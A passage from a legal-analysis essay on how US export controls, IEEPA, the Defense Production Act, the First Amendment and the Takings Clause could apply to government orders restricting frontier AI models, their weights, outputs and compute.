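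The other provision, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), requires no such process. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* allows Commerce to notify a company individually that it needs a licence for "specific exports". Commerce can do so only if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will serve military intelligence in a listed country, such as China, Russia or Venezuela. Commerce reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial, so the requirement is close to a ban.

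Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for finding such a risk, but found no precedent for using the rule against every foreigner in the world. The government's best defence of that breadth is practical. A Chinese military unit can open an account through a company in Canada, so a ban on Chinese customers alone might stop very few spies. A judge who defers to the government on threats could accept this. But the same reasoning would let Commerce restrict almost any useful software sold abroad, which is hard to reconcile with a rule about specific exports. Lutnick's letter also failed to explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

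### Is using a model an export?

Both provisions require an export, reexport or transfer of a controlled item. Commerce's regulations treat sending an item out of the country as an export, and they also cover "deemed exports", in which someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. According to Axios, Lutnick again wrote of "deemed exports" when he relaxed the controls on Mythos 5 on 26 June, so Commerce had not abandoned its theory.

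A Fable 5 user sends a prompt to a server and gets an answer back, but the weights stay on the server. In 2016 Commerce explained that merely having potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown also cited advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which Commerce did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. All three were still on the department's website in June 2026. Under *Loper Bright*, a consistent older view should carry more weight than a new one that first appears in a letter to one company.

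The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, cited the bill as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use. The bill is only modest evidence of this, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt, and one chamber's vote in 2026 cannot settle what Congress meant in 2018.

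Commerce's best argument is based on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. A foreign laboratory that succeeded could get much of what it would gain by stealing the weights. Commerce can therefore argue that access reveals the technology even when no file is transferred. Anthropic would find the premise awkward to dispute, because it has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extract its models' abilities this way.

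The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing a model's answers to object code, the version of a program that computers run. Object code is translated from source code, which programmers write and people can read. An engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, but Commerce's rules still exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, a model's answers should not count as a release just because someone might use them for distillation.

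The comparison works well for foreign nationals in the United States but less completely for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country can still be an export. For those users, Anthropic would have to make the simpler argument that they receive no code at all. The distillation argument also fits most customers badly, because copying a model takes far more queries than, for example, a Canadian developer sends when testing legal software. Commerce might be able to justify a limit on mass querying, but it would struggle to justify a ban that covers even a single query.

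Rozenshtein also considered a narrower theory, under which some of the models' answers are controlled technology. Commerce's definition of technology includes information needed to develop or use certain controlled items, and working attack code might qualify. This theory avoids the dispute over release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled items that their answers would help make. The theory would better support an order to block attack code, which is close to what Anthropic's new classifier did.

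The order was easiest to defend as applied to foreign employees who could work directly with the weights. The weights are the technology itself, so giving a foreign employee access to them is probably a release. A judge could have upheld that part of the order and rejected the rest. Rozenshtein warned, however, that such a restriction might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

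Anthropic could also have invoked the major questions doctrine, since Commerce was claiming a new power that could reach most American cloud software with foreign users. Arnold & Porter expected challengers to use the tariff opinion against export restrictions. But Commerce regularly controls technology exports, and this order covered only two models from one company. The doctrine would be more useful against a general rule that treated all remote access as an export.

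### The exemption from the APA

A company could be right about much of this and still lose, because the export statute is exempt from much of the APA. According to the text on govinfo, the exemption covers the APA's main provisions on rulemaking and judicial review, with exceptions for certain penalty proceedings. But the duty to seek public comment under § 4817 still applies, because Congress wrote it into the export statute.

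In *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, Moloney (2025) was concerned about how *Loper Bright* would affect Commerce's export control bureau, which relies on broad terms such as "national security". The effect is smaller than it might seem, because export controls are exempt from parts of the APA, including section 706, on which the Court based *Loper Bright*. Judges would still read the export statute for themselves, but a challenger needs more than the better reading to win an ultra vires claim.

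Two decisions from 2022 illustrate the difficulty of challenging export controls in court. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo*, a spinning company in Xinjiang challenged Commerce's decision to restrict exports to it over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit (2022) considered the company's claim that Commerce had acted beyond its legal authority (ultra vires), but upheld the denial of a preliminary injunction because Commerce had not violated any clear command in the statute. The D.C. Circuit (2022) also ruled against FedEx, which had argued that Commerce could not hold it liable for unknowingly carrying illegal exports.

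The major questions doctrine is hard to apply to an ultra vires claim, because the doctrine requires the government to show clear authorisation, while the claim usually requires the company to show a clear prohibition. Most of Anthropic's arguments about releases and deemed exports would not meet that standard. An argument based on § 4817(b)(4) is more likely to meet it. Under that provision, the secretary "may not control" certain technology, including anything covered by IEEPA's exception for informational materials.

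### Informational materials under IEEPA

Since 1988 Congress has barred presidents from using IEEPA to restrict trade in informational materials, even indirectly. The exception covers publications, films, photographs and news feeds, among other things, and a 1994 amendment made clear that it applies in any format. In 2020 two federal judges relied on this exception when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app. They reasoned that restricting the app would also restrict the videos and other material that people shared on it.

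Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the June order, made a similar argument about Fable 5. A written answer looks like information, but the Treasury Department, which runs most sanctions under IEEPA, has long limited the exception to material that already exists at the time of the transaction, and a model writes its answer only after the user asks. The statute contains no such limit. *Loper Bright* could matter here, because IEEPA has no general exemption from the APA and a judge would not have to accept Treasury's reading. Treasury could still argue that a rule it has followed for decades deserves some respect.

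Congress also excluded from the exception some material that export law already controls for reasons such as national security or nonproliferation. The government might use this exclusion to restrict detailed instructions for a weapon. But it would be circular to rely on the June order itself as the existing control.

The Harvard Law Review essay described the informational-materials exception as a limit that export controls lack. That is mistaken for controls under § 4817, where Congress incorporated the exception. But the exception limits only controls under that subsection, and Commerce could answer that the military-intelligence rule rests on other powers in the Export Control Reform Act. If that is right, Legion's best argument would defeat only half of the order's legal basis.

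IEEPA would have suited the June order better than export law in one respect. It covers transactions in property in which a foreigner has an interest, so the government would not have had to prove that anything was exported. Treasury's Russia sanctions already restrict some cloud services under it. Presidents have also regularly used IEEPA to block transactions, whereas they had never used it to impose tariffs. However, the president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes mainly from abroad. Foreign hackers could qualify, but a flaw that Amazon researchers had found in an American model would not be enough by itself.

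### Stopping work under the Defense Production Act

Neither export controls nor IEEPA would easily stop an American company from training a model for American customers. The Defense Production Act fits better because it covers domestic industry. It lets a president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence and require companies to put defence orders ahead of other work. These powers expire unless Congress renews them.

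Most of the discussion so far has been about whether the government can force a company to supply something. When Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February, Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the government's authority depended on what it was demanding. An order for the version of Claude that Anthropic already sold, on its usual terms, would be the easiest to defend. It is less clear that the government could make the company drop its usage limits. An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder still to justify, because it looks like a demand for a new product.

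Officials could also use the allocation power to stop work. Commerce's regulations under the Act allow them to direct a company to stop or reduce production of an item. In October 1942 the War Production Board used an earlier allocation law to order most American gold mines to close, hoping that the miners and their equipment would move to copper and other metals needed for the war.

The Board stopped one kind of work to supply another. A president who needed computing power for a military project could probably do the same by assigning data centres to it, even if a company had to abandon a training run. But a president who stopped the run because the finished model might be dangerous would be regulating a product, not allocating chips. Government lawyers could point out that the Act lets him allocate resources on whatever conditions he thinks necessary, but officials relied on similarly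 broad words in the pandemic cases and lost.

Other parts of the Act also favour the company. A president generally may use the allocation power to control the distribution of a material in the civilian market only if the material is scarce and essential to national defence. Advanced chips might meet that test, but it makes little sense to call a dangerous model scarce. Congress also exempted regulations under the Act from the APA's rulemaking procedures, but not from judicial review. A company could therefore ask the judge for the best reading of "allocate", which it could not do as easily under the export statute.

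A president might try to avoid the problem by finding a military use for the chips just before the training run. If the military then left the chips idle, the company could argue that the stated reason was a pretext, as the challengers did in the census case.

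## Whether code, weights and model outputs are protected speech

An order that Congress has clearly authorised can still violate the First Amendment. A judge must first decide whether the order restricts speech. The answer may differ for the code that engineers write, the weights that training produces, the text a model generates and the developer's choices about how the model behaves.

### Source code

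Source code has the clearest protection. In the 1990s, federal rules required a licence to export strong encryption software, and posting it online could count as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. He argued that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. A Ninth Circuit panel agreed in *Bernstein* (1999) and held the licensing rules unconstitutional. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding, though courts can still treat it as persuasive. The government relaxed its rules before the full court could rule.

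*Junger v. Daley* (2000) binds federal trial courts in the Sixth Circuit, which includes Ohio and Michigan. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because people use it to exchange ideas. But the court told judges to consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

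*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, which Eric Corley's magazine had posted. The Second Circuit agreed that computer code can be speech, but still upheld an order forbidding Corley to post the program. The order targeted what the program did when run, and people could run it without understanding the ideas in it.

The code used to train a language model is fairly similar to Bernstein's program. Mark and Scher note that engineers write, discuss and refine this code, often using techniques taught in graduate courses, and conclude that the First Amendment probably protects it. They expect weaker protection for a company's proprietary code than for academic work. An order to stop running the code is much easier to defend than an order to stop publishing it, because a training run does not convey ideas to anyone.

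### Weights

Lawyers disagree about whether weights are expressive. Mark and Scher argue that they are not, because nobody discusses a model's trillions of numbers one by one, and because the numbers instruct a machine. They compare weights to object code and read *Bernstein* as denying object code protection, but the panel expressed no opinion on that question, partly because it had no evidence that cryptographers used object code to communicate.

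Lawfare reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a comment warning the government that export controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment. They relied on the source code cases. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) also argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to stop people from publishing and using open models.

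One argument that model weights are protected speech is that researchers publish them so that others can check their results, study how the model works and build on it. Another is that a file can convey information even if nobody can read it unaided. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down Vermont's restrictions on selling and using pharmacy records for marketing, and said that creating and sharing information is speech. Weights also record statistical patterns from a model's training text, though few people download them to study those patterns.

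Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on advanced AI models, made a similar argument. Contributors to Lawfare called the First Amendment objections to the bill "quite weak". *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) examines the same division between functional and expressive uses.

The functional view fits a commercial release better, because most customers want a model that works. It fits less well when a university laboratory publishes weights with a paper so that critics can test its claims. A company that wants protection should therefore submit sworn statements from researchers about what they learn from published weights. The *Bernstein* panel lacked this kind of evidence for object code. A judge could also avoid the question by assuming that weights are speech and upholding the order anyway.

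### Outputs and the right to receive information

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself following months of intimate exchanges with one of its characters. The company moved to dismiss on First Amendment grounds. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. But she let the company assert its users' right to receive speech, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. *The Listener's First Amendment* observes that the company could therefore assert this right over output that the court had not yet recognized as speech.

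The parties settled without a definitive answer on whether the First Amendment protects AI outputs, according to *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026). Another court may have to decide soon. MTSU's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* cites a tracker listing nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. In one, a widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. She has urged a federal court to reject OpenAI's First Amendment defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

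The main argument against protecting model outputs is that no person intends to express them. A developer does not know which sentences its model will write, and the model has no constitutional rights. Salib (2024) argues that outputs are not protected speech and that treating them as protected would threaten safety laws. Mark and Scher agree that a model has no speech rights, but expect courts to protect its text as the speech of the person using it. Their argument is strong when someone asks a model to polish a campaign leaflet, but weaker when someone asks a question without knowing what the answer will be.

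The right to receive information covers that second case better, because it does not depend on who or what produced the answer. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold certain communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court relied on the rights of the Americans receiving the mail, so it did not matter whether the foreign senders had any. An American customer could use *Lamont* to challenge an order withdrawing a model, even if the developer chose not to sue.

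Denying all protection would also have troubling results. FIRE, a free-speech group, warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), filed in *Garcia*, that the government would then have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* gives the example of a rule that chatbots may recognise only two genders. The Supreme Court would probably not uphold such a rule just because a machine wrote the sentences.

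Even if model outputs are speech, the government can still restrict the kinds of speech it can restrict from people. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* lists defamation, incitement, true threats and obscenity as examples. Some outputs are closer to actions. If an AI agent writes a command that breaks into a hospital's server, its developer can hardly claim a First Amendment right to have the server run it.

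### The developer's choices

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reviewed Texas and Florida laws limiting how social media companies could moderate posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority said that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own content standards. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) applies this reasoning to developers' choices about training data, alignment and guardrails, which shape a model's tone and which requests it refuses.

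The majority left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool determines which posts qualify. Her question makes it harder for AI developers to claim First Amendment protection for model outputs, because they set general aims but do not review each answer. A developer has a stronger claim if it wrote a specific rule and trained the model to follow it.

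In August 2026, in a case about California's law on addictive feeds, a federal judge in San Jose ruled that blocking speech was protected by the First Amendment but recommending it was not. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) strongly criticised the ruling. If other judges followed it, a developer might have more protection for its model's refusals than for its answers.

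*The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) bases a free-speech claim on Claude's constitution, a document of values that Anthropic's staff write and use to train Claude. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites expressing a message she rejected. By the same reasoning, the government might not be able to make Anthropic retrain Claude to express different values.

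This argument could help against an order under the Defense Production Act to remove Claude's safeguards. But in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld a law that pressed law schools to admit military recruiters, mainly because it regulated what the schools did, not what they said. Government lawyers could say the same of an order to let Claude analyse drone footage. Anthropic would have a stronger objection if the order dictated what Claude said about the morality of war. The company's successful retaliation claim in California did not depend on this argument, because that claim concerned its own public statements.

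### How a court chooses the level of scrutiny

Once a court finds that an order restricts speech, the level of scrutiny determines how much the government must prove.

| Kind of rule | What the government must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content-based: depends on the subject or message | A compelling interest and the least restrictive way of serving it (strict scrutiny) | A ban on chatbot answers about abortion |
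| Content-neutral: limits speech for reasons unrelated to its message | An important interest and no substantially greater burden on speech than necessary (intermediate scrutiny) | A limit on loudspeakers at night |
| Regulation of conduct with no expressive element | A rational reason | A safety code for data centres |

Courts judge laws that restrict expressive conduct by the test in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld David O'Brien's conviction for burning his draft card in protest against the Vietnam War. Such a law survives if the government has the power to make it, it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and it restricts expression no more than necessary. In O'Brien's case, the government wanted people to keep their draft cards so that the draft would run smoothly, whatever they thought of the war.

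A court may apply no First Amendment scrutiny to a rule that targets non-expressive conduct, even if enforcing it also reduces speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court let New York close a bookshop because of prostitution on the premises. A regulator that shut down a data centre over a fire hazard could rely on *Arcara*, even though the models running there would stop answering questions.

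Orders based on a model's dangerous abilities are harder to classify. A regulator that forbids instructions for making a pathogen is concerned about what people might do with them, but it has to read the text to know whether the rule applies. The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the 2010 case on training for listed terrorist groups. The government argued that the law regulated conduct, but the Court disagreed because the plaintiffs' liability depended on what they said. It applied a more demanding test than *O'Brien*'s and still upheld the law. The government can therefore win a case even if the court applies the more demanding test.

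### *TikTok v. Garland*

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would stop American app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent on 17 January 2025, a week after hearing argument and two days before the deadline.

The government argued that China could use TikTok to collect data on about 170 million American users and to secretly manipulate what they saw. The concern about manipulation was related to content, so it could have triggered strict scrutiny. The Court relied instead on the concern about data collection and concluded that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone.

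The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied to a law about corporate ownership, treated the law as content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny. A month earlier, the D.C. Circuit had upheld the same law after assuming that strict scrutiny applied. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought the First Amendment clearly applied, and Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that the law was content-neutral. The case shows that a strong security justification can be enough to uphold a measure affecting millions of speakers, but it leaves open which test a lower court should use for an AI model.

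The Court also called its ruling narrow and gave weight to Congress's predictions about a foreign adversary. An official who withdraws an American company's model overnight has no such predictions from Congress to cite. TikTok could also have kept operating if ByteDance sold it, whereas a developer under a withdrawal order may have no way to satisfy the government.

### Prior restraint

Courts are most suspicious of a prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech before it happens. The leading case is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Minnesota officials had used a public nuisance law to shut down a newspaper that accused local officials of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the publisher, reasoning that the state could punish libel afterwards but not silence the paper in advance. It allowed rare exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates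 of troopships in wartime.

In June 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Fifteen days after the first temporary restraining order, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a ban on publication. The justices wrote nine separate opinions. Courts often use the test from Justice Potter Stewart's, which allows publication to be blocked only if disclosure will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Several justices also thought it important that Congress had not authorised the government to seek such an order.

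The government won an injunction in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). A magazine planned to publish an article, based largely on public sources, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Judge Robert Warren blocked it in March, fearing that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers case because those documents were historical, while the article contained technical information, and because the Atomic Energy Act expressly authorised an injunction. In September a newspaper printed a letter with similar information, and the government dropped the case before the appeals court ruled. This ended the injunction and left only a trial judge's ruling as precedent.

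A licensing system is also a prior restraint if speakers need official permission. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction and required three safeguards:

1. The censor, not the speaker, must go to court and prove that the speech is unprotected.
2. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and do no more than preserve the status quo.
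3. The court must decide promptly.

The *Bernstein* panel found that the encryption rules lacked adequate safeguards because not every application had a firm deadline for a decision and applicants had no meaningful judicial review. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic had similar defects, since Commerce set itself no deadline in it and undertook no court proceedings. But *Freedman* would require these safeguards only if the order restricted speech because of its content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court did not require them for a content-neutral permit system for large park events. Mark and Scher expect courts to uphold a licensing system for AI models as this milder kind of administrative restraint, but to treat an order classifying AI research as a classic prior restraint.

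### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, and reported them to the government. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, then asked AI companies to stop this kind of research. According to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, Google had nearly stopped its work in November, and OpenAI had also paused. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026).

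The companies have not called it a pause. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods and were strengthening safeguards against new attacks. They also warned that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies should do such sensitive work.

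A request that a company can freely refuse does not violate the First Amendment. A researcher who sued would have to show that officials coerced the company, as the publishers showed of the officials in *Bantam Books*, and that the coercion stopped the research. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to government pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs could not link their injuries closely enough to that pressure. A researcher could cite VandeHei's report that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which suggests that a company may face consequences for refusing. But Altman's public support for the government's role would make coercion at OpenAI harder to prove.

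The NSA is considering further rules and has proposed security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limits on customers' ability to find weaknesses with AI, and a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. If they became requirements, the companies could challenge them, and officials would have to identify a statute that authorised each one. The Atomic Energy Act would not authorise them, because it covers nuclear secrets.

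A ban on publishing the findings would be a classic prior restraint. The companies' statement that the weaknesses are not an "immediate threat to the public" would count against the government under Stewart's test. But that statement might not apply to a complete method that anyone could use. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that one widely used encryption standard was "broken", a word cryptographers use more loosely than most people. If the method could expose bank and hospital systems before their owners replaced the encryption, the government could make a serious case for delaying publication.

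An order to stop the research itself would be less clearly a restraint on speech. Running a model on a mathematical problem is conduct, and the government can regulate dangerous experiments. But unlike an experiment that could cause an explosion or infection, proving a theorem would lead to harm only through what someone later did with the result, so a judge might conclude that the government was really trying to suppress the information.

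Requiring a clearance or a first look would resemble the licensing system in *Freedman*. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that the export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required prior approval to disclose privately developed cryptographic ideas, partly because the rules did not provide for prompt judicial review. The NSA could avoid much of the problem by persuading researchers to accept clearances voluntarily. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's agreement to submit his writing for review. Once a company's cryptographers had signed similar agreements, they would find it much harder to object to secrecy.

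The companies could also argue that a restraint would not work. Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. The government could reply that even 90 days would help defenders. That argument would support a short delay tied to replacing vulnerable systems, but not an indefinite pause.

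### Three orders on the same facts

If government testers found that a new model could write working attacks on the software that runs hospitals, officials could withdraw the model, forbid the company to publish its weights, or require it to block attack code.

If the government ordered a company to withdraw a model from everyone, it would say that it objected to the model's hacking ability, not its opinions, so a judge would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. Protecting hospitals from hacking is plainly an important interest, but the order would also stop translations, legal research and political essays. If the company already had a filter as effective as the classifier Anthropic built in June, a judge could conclude that withdrawal burdened far more speech than necessary. Without a reliable filter, the government could more easily justify withdrawing the model until the company built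 one.

Anyone with a model's weights can remove a filter or train the model to ignore its safeguards, so the government might forbid the company to publish the weights. The company could still offer the model on its own servers. If weights are not expressive, the government needs only a rational reason for the order. If they are, it would rely on *Corley* and argue that the order was aimed at what the weights do. The company would answer that the order is a prior restraint and must therefore meet Stewart's test.

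The government's best precedent on interim relief is *Defense Distributed v. Department of State* (2016), about computer files for making guns with 3D printers. The Fifth Circuit refused to let a company put the files back online during its lawsuit, because they would then remain available even if the government won. It did not decide whether the files were protected speech. The same reasoning would favour the government until an AI company published its model's weights. An order would achieve little after that, and Commerce's export rules exempt software that is already widely available, according to the Harvard Law Review essay.

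The order to block attack code is the easiest to defend, even though it might face the strictest test. The company could call it content-based because it singles out a kind of output by subject. But the government has a compelling interest in protecting hospitals, and users could still ask the model anything else. The government could also argue that working attack code is a tool, and that the order restricts its function, as in *Corley*.

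The order's chances in court would depend largely on its wording. A ban on all discussion of hospital security would also stop the engineers who repair the software from discussing its flaws. Critics make a similar objection to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that "nudify" photographs, which xAI is challenging. According to Techdirt, that law also covers images made with consent. Officials would have a better chance with an order that covered only working attacks on named systems, exempted approved security testers and ended once the hospitals had installed repairs.

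## Compensation for deleted weights and seized compute

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause can require the government to pay a company just compensation even if an emergency order was lawful. A company that loses a data centre or a model to such an order must prove that the government took its property and show what the property was worth.

### What counts as a taking

Owners have the best chance of compensation when the government physically takes their property. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a federal programme made raisin growers hand over part of their crop to keep prices up. The Supreme Court held that the government must pay for goods it appropriates, just as it must for land. According to Justia's *Just Compensation*, the Court rejected the officials' argument that the growers had chosen to enter the raisin market, because selling produce is not a "special government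 benefit".

The rule also covers government-authorised access to private property. California let union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, and in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) the Court called this a physical taking even though the growers kept their land. Giving a measure another name does not stop it from being a taking. Reason (2026) argued that Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to seize stakes in AI companies would be a taking even though he called it a "one-time 50 percent tax".

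Owners find it harder to win compensation when an order leaves them in possession of their property but limits how they can use it. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina before a new law stopped him from building on them. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court held that a rule removing all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, unless property or nuisance law already forbade that use.

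If some value remains, judges apply the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), in which the owner of Grand Central Terminal was denied compensation for a ban on building a tower above it. They weigh the economic impact, the character of the government's action, and the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested. *Per Se Non-Takings*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, notes that owners tend to win under fixed rules and the government under *Penn Central*. A company will therefore try to describe an order as a physical seizure.

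### Why the remedy is usually money

A court will not normally block a taking if the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. Claims against the United States for more than $10,000 go to the Court of Federal Claims, which awards money but has no general power to stop an agency's order. The owner has six years to sue.

Payment is slow. Landlords who sued in July 2021 over the CDC's pandemic eviction ban still had no award in November 2025 (Poist, 2025, *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win*). Such awards usually come from a permanent Treasury fund, not the agency's own budget, so the official who signs an order may never bear the cost. The possibility of owing billions might worry the White House or Congress, but it will seldom delay an order.

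The Court of Federal Claims cannot hear a company's claim if the company already has a case pending in another court on substantially the same facts. So a company that first asks a district court to block an order must usually finish that case before it claims compensation.

### Seized data centres

Wartime seizures are a close precedent for an order taking control of compute. In 1943 the US government took possession of the country's coal mines to avert a strike. The Pewee Coal Company's managers kept running its mine as government agents, under signs declaring it United States property. Government lawyers later called the takeover a formality, but in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) the Supreme Court treated it as a taking. The company recovered only the losses caused by a pay award it had to accept under government control, a little over $2,200.

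The government would probably also owe compensation if the president put a data centre under a federal agency's control, even if the company's own engineers kept running it. An order giving government staff a few hours a day on the company's chips would resemble the union visits in *Cedar Point*.

Many AI companies, however, rent their computing power and may get no compensation if the government seizes it. Omnia Commercial Company had a contract to buy steel plate below the market price, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output during the First World War. In *Omnia v. United States* (1923), the Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it, so Omnia was owed no compensation. But in *International Paper v. United States* (1931), a mill won compensation after a wartime order diverted river water from it, because its right to use the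 water was itself property.

An AI company that leases a particular building or set of machines is in roughly the mill's position. A company that has only bought a quantity of cloud computing is closer to Omnia's position, as is a customer whose contract gives it access to a model. If the government seized the chips, the cloud provider would be paid for them, while the developer could lose a training run without compensation.

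### Deleting, copying and banning weights

Weights are easy to copy, so the government can obtain them without taking any of the company's tangible property. Copyright may not protect weights, because it requires a human author and an automated process produces them. Developers rely mainly on trade secrecy, which protects information that gives a business an advantage because competitors do not have it.

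The Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to submit safety data on its pesticides to the Environmental Protection Agency. It had spent more than $23.6 million on the data, and it sued over a law that let the agency disclose them and use them to assess competitors' products.

Whether the agency had taken Monsanto's property depended on the law in force when the company submitted each set of data. From October 1972 to September 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. Monsanto had no such guarantee when it submitted earlier data, and it had notice from the statute that the agency might disclose later data.

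An order to erase every copy of a model's weights gives the company its strongest claim. The government gains no asset, but *Monsanto* repeats an older principle that a taking depends on what the owner loses. The company would argue that erasing files on its own drives is a physical taking, while the government would argue that it is regulating a dangerous product. The claim would be weaker if the company had already published the weights, because it would have no secret left to lose and could get a copy back from anyone who had one.

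**Forced copying.** A company forced to hand over a copy of its model still has a working one. In *Valancourt Books v. Garland*, a small print-on-demand publisher objected to giving the Copyright Office free copies of its books. The D.C. Circuit found a taking, according to the Congressional Research Service's *D.C. Circuit Finds Mandatory Copyright Deposit Requirement an Unconstitutional Taking*. But the court limited its ruling to physical books and did not decide whether the office could demand electronic copies (D.C. Circuit, 2023).

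An agency that seized a company's drives would have to pay for them, but the information on them is worth much more. The larger claim would depend on what officials did with the weights. If they tested a copy in a sealed facility and then erased it, the company would keep its lead over competitors and lose little. If they gave the copy to a rival, they could destroy its value as a secret. If they ran it for agencies that would otherwise have paid for the service, the company could claim a licence fee. Similarly, Copyhype points out that taking a digital copy of a copyrighted work does not transfer the owner's exclusive rights in it.

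A company that shares weights voluntarily should first get a written promise of confidentiality, because the ruling in *Monsanto* depended on such promises. A compulsory demand also raises the separate question of whether it is an unreasonable search.

A company that is allowed to keep its weights but banned from running them has a weak takings claim. *Lucas* concerned land, and the Court said there that owners of other property should expect new rules that might make it worthless. The loss may also not be total, because the company could still study the model or use it to train a successor. The D.C. Circuit rejected TikTok's takings claim in 2024 partly because a sale was still possible.

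Claims over short bans are weaker still. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking. Anthropic would therefore have had almost no prospect of compensation for the eighteen-day export order in June. If a ban lasted longer, Anthropic could argue that nobody had regulated AI models this way when it paid to train them. The government would reply that Anthropic's own warnings about dangerous models should have led it to expect rules. In *Monsanto*, the Court did count public concern about the pesticide industry against the company, but pesticides had also been heavily regulated for decades.

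### Destruction from necessity

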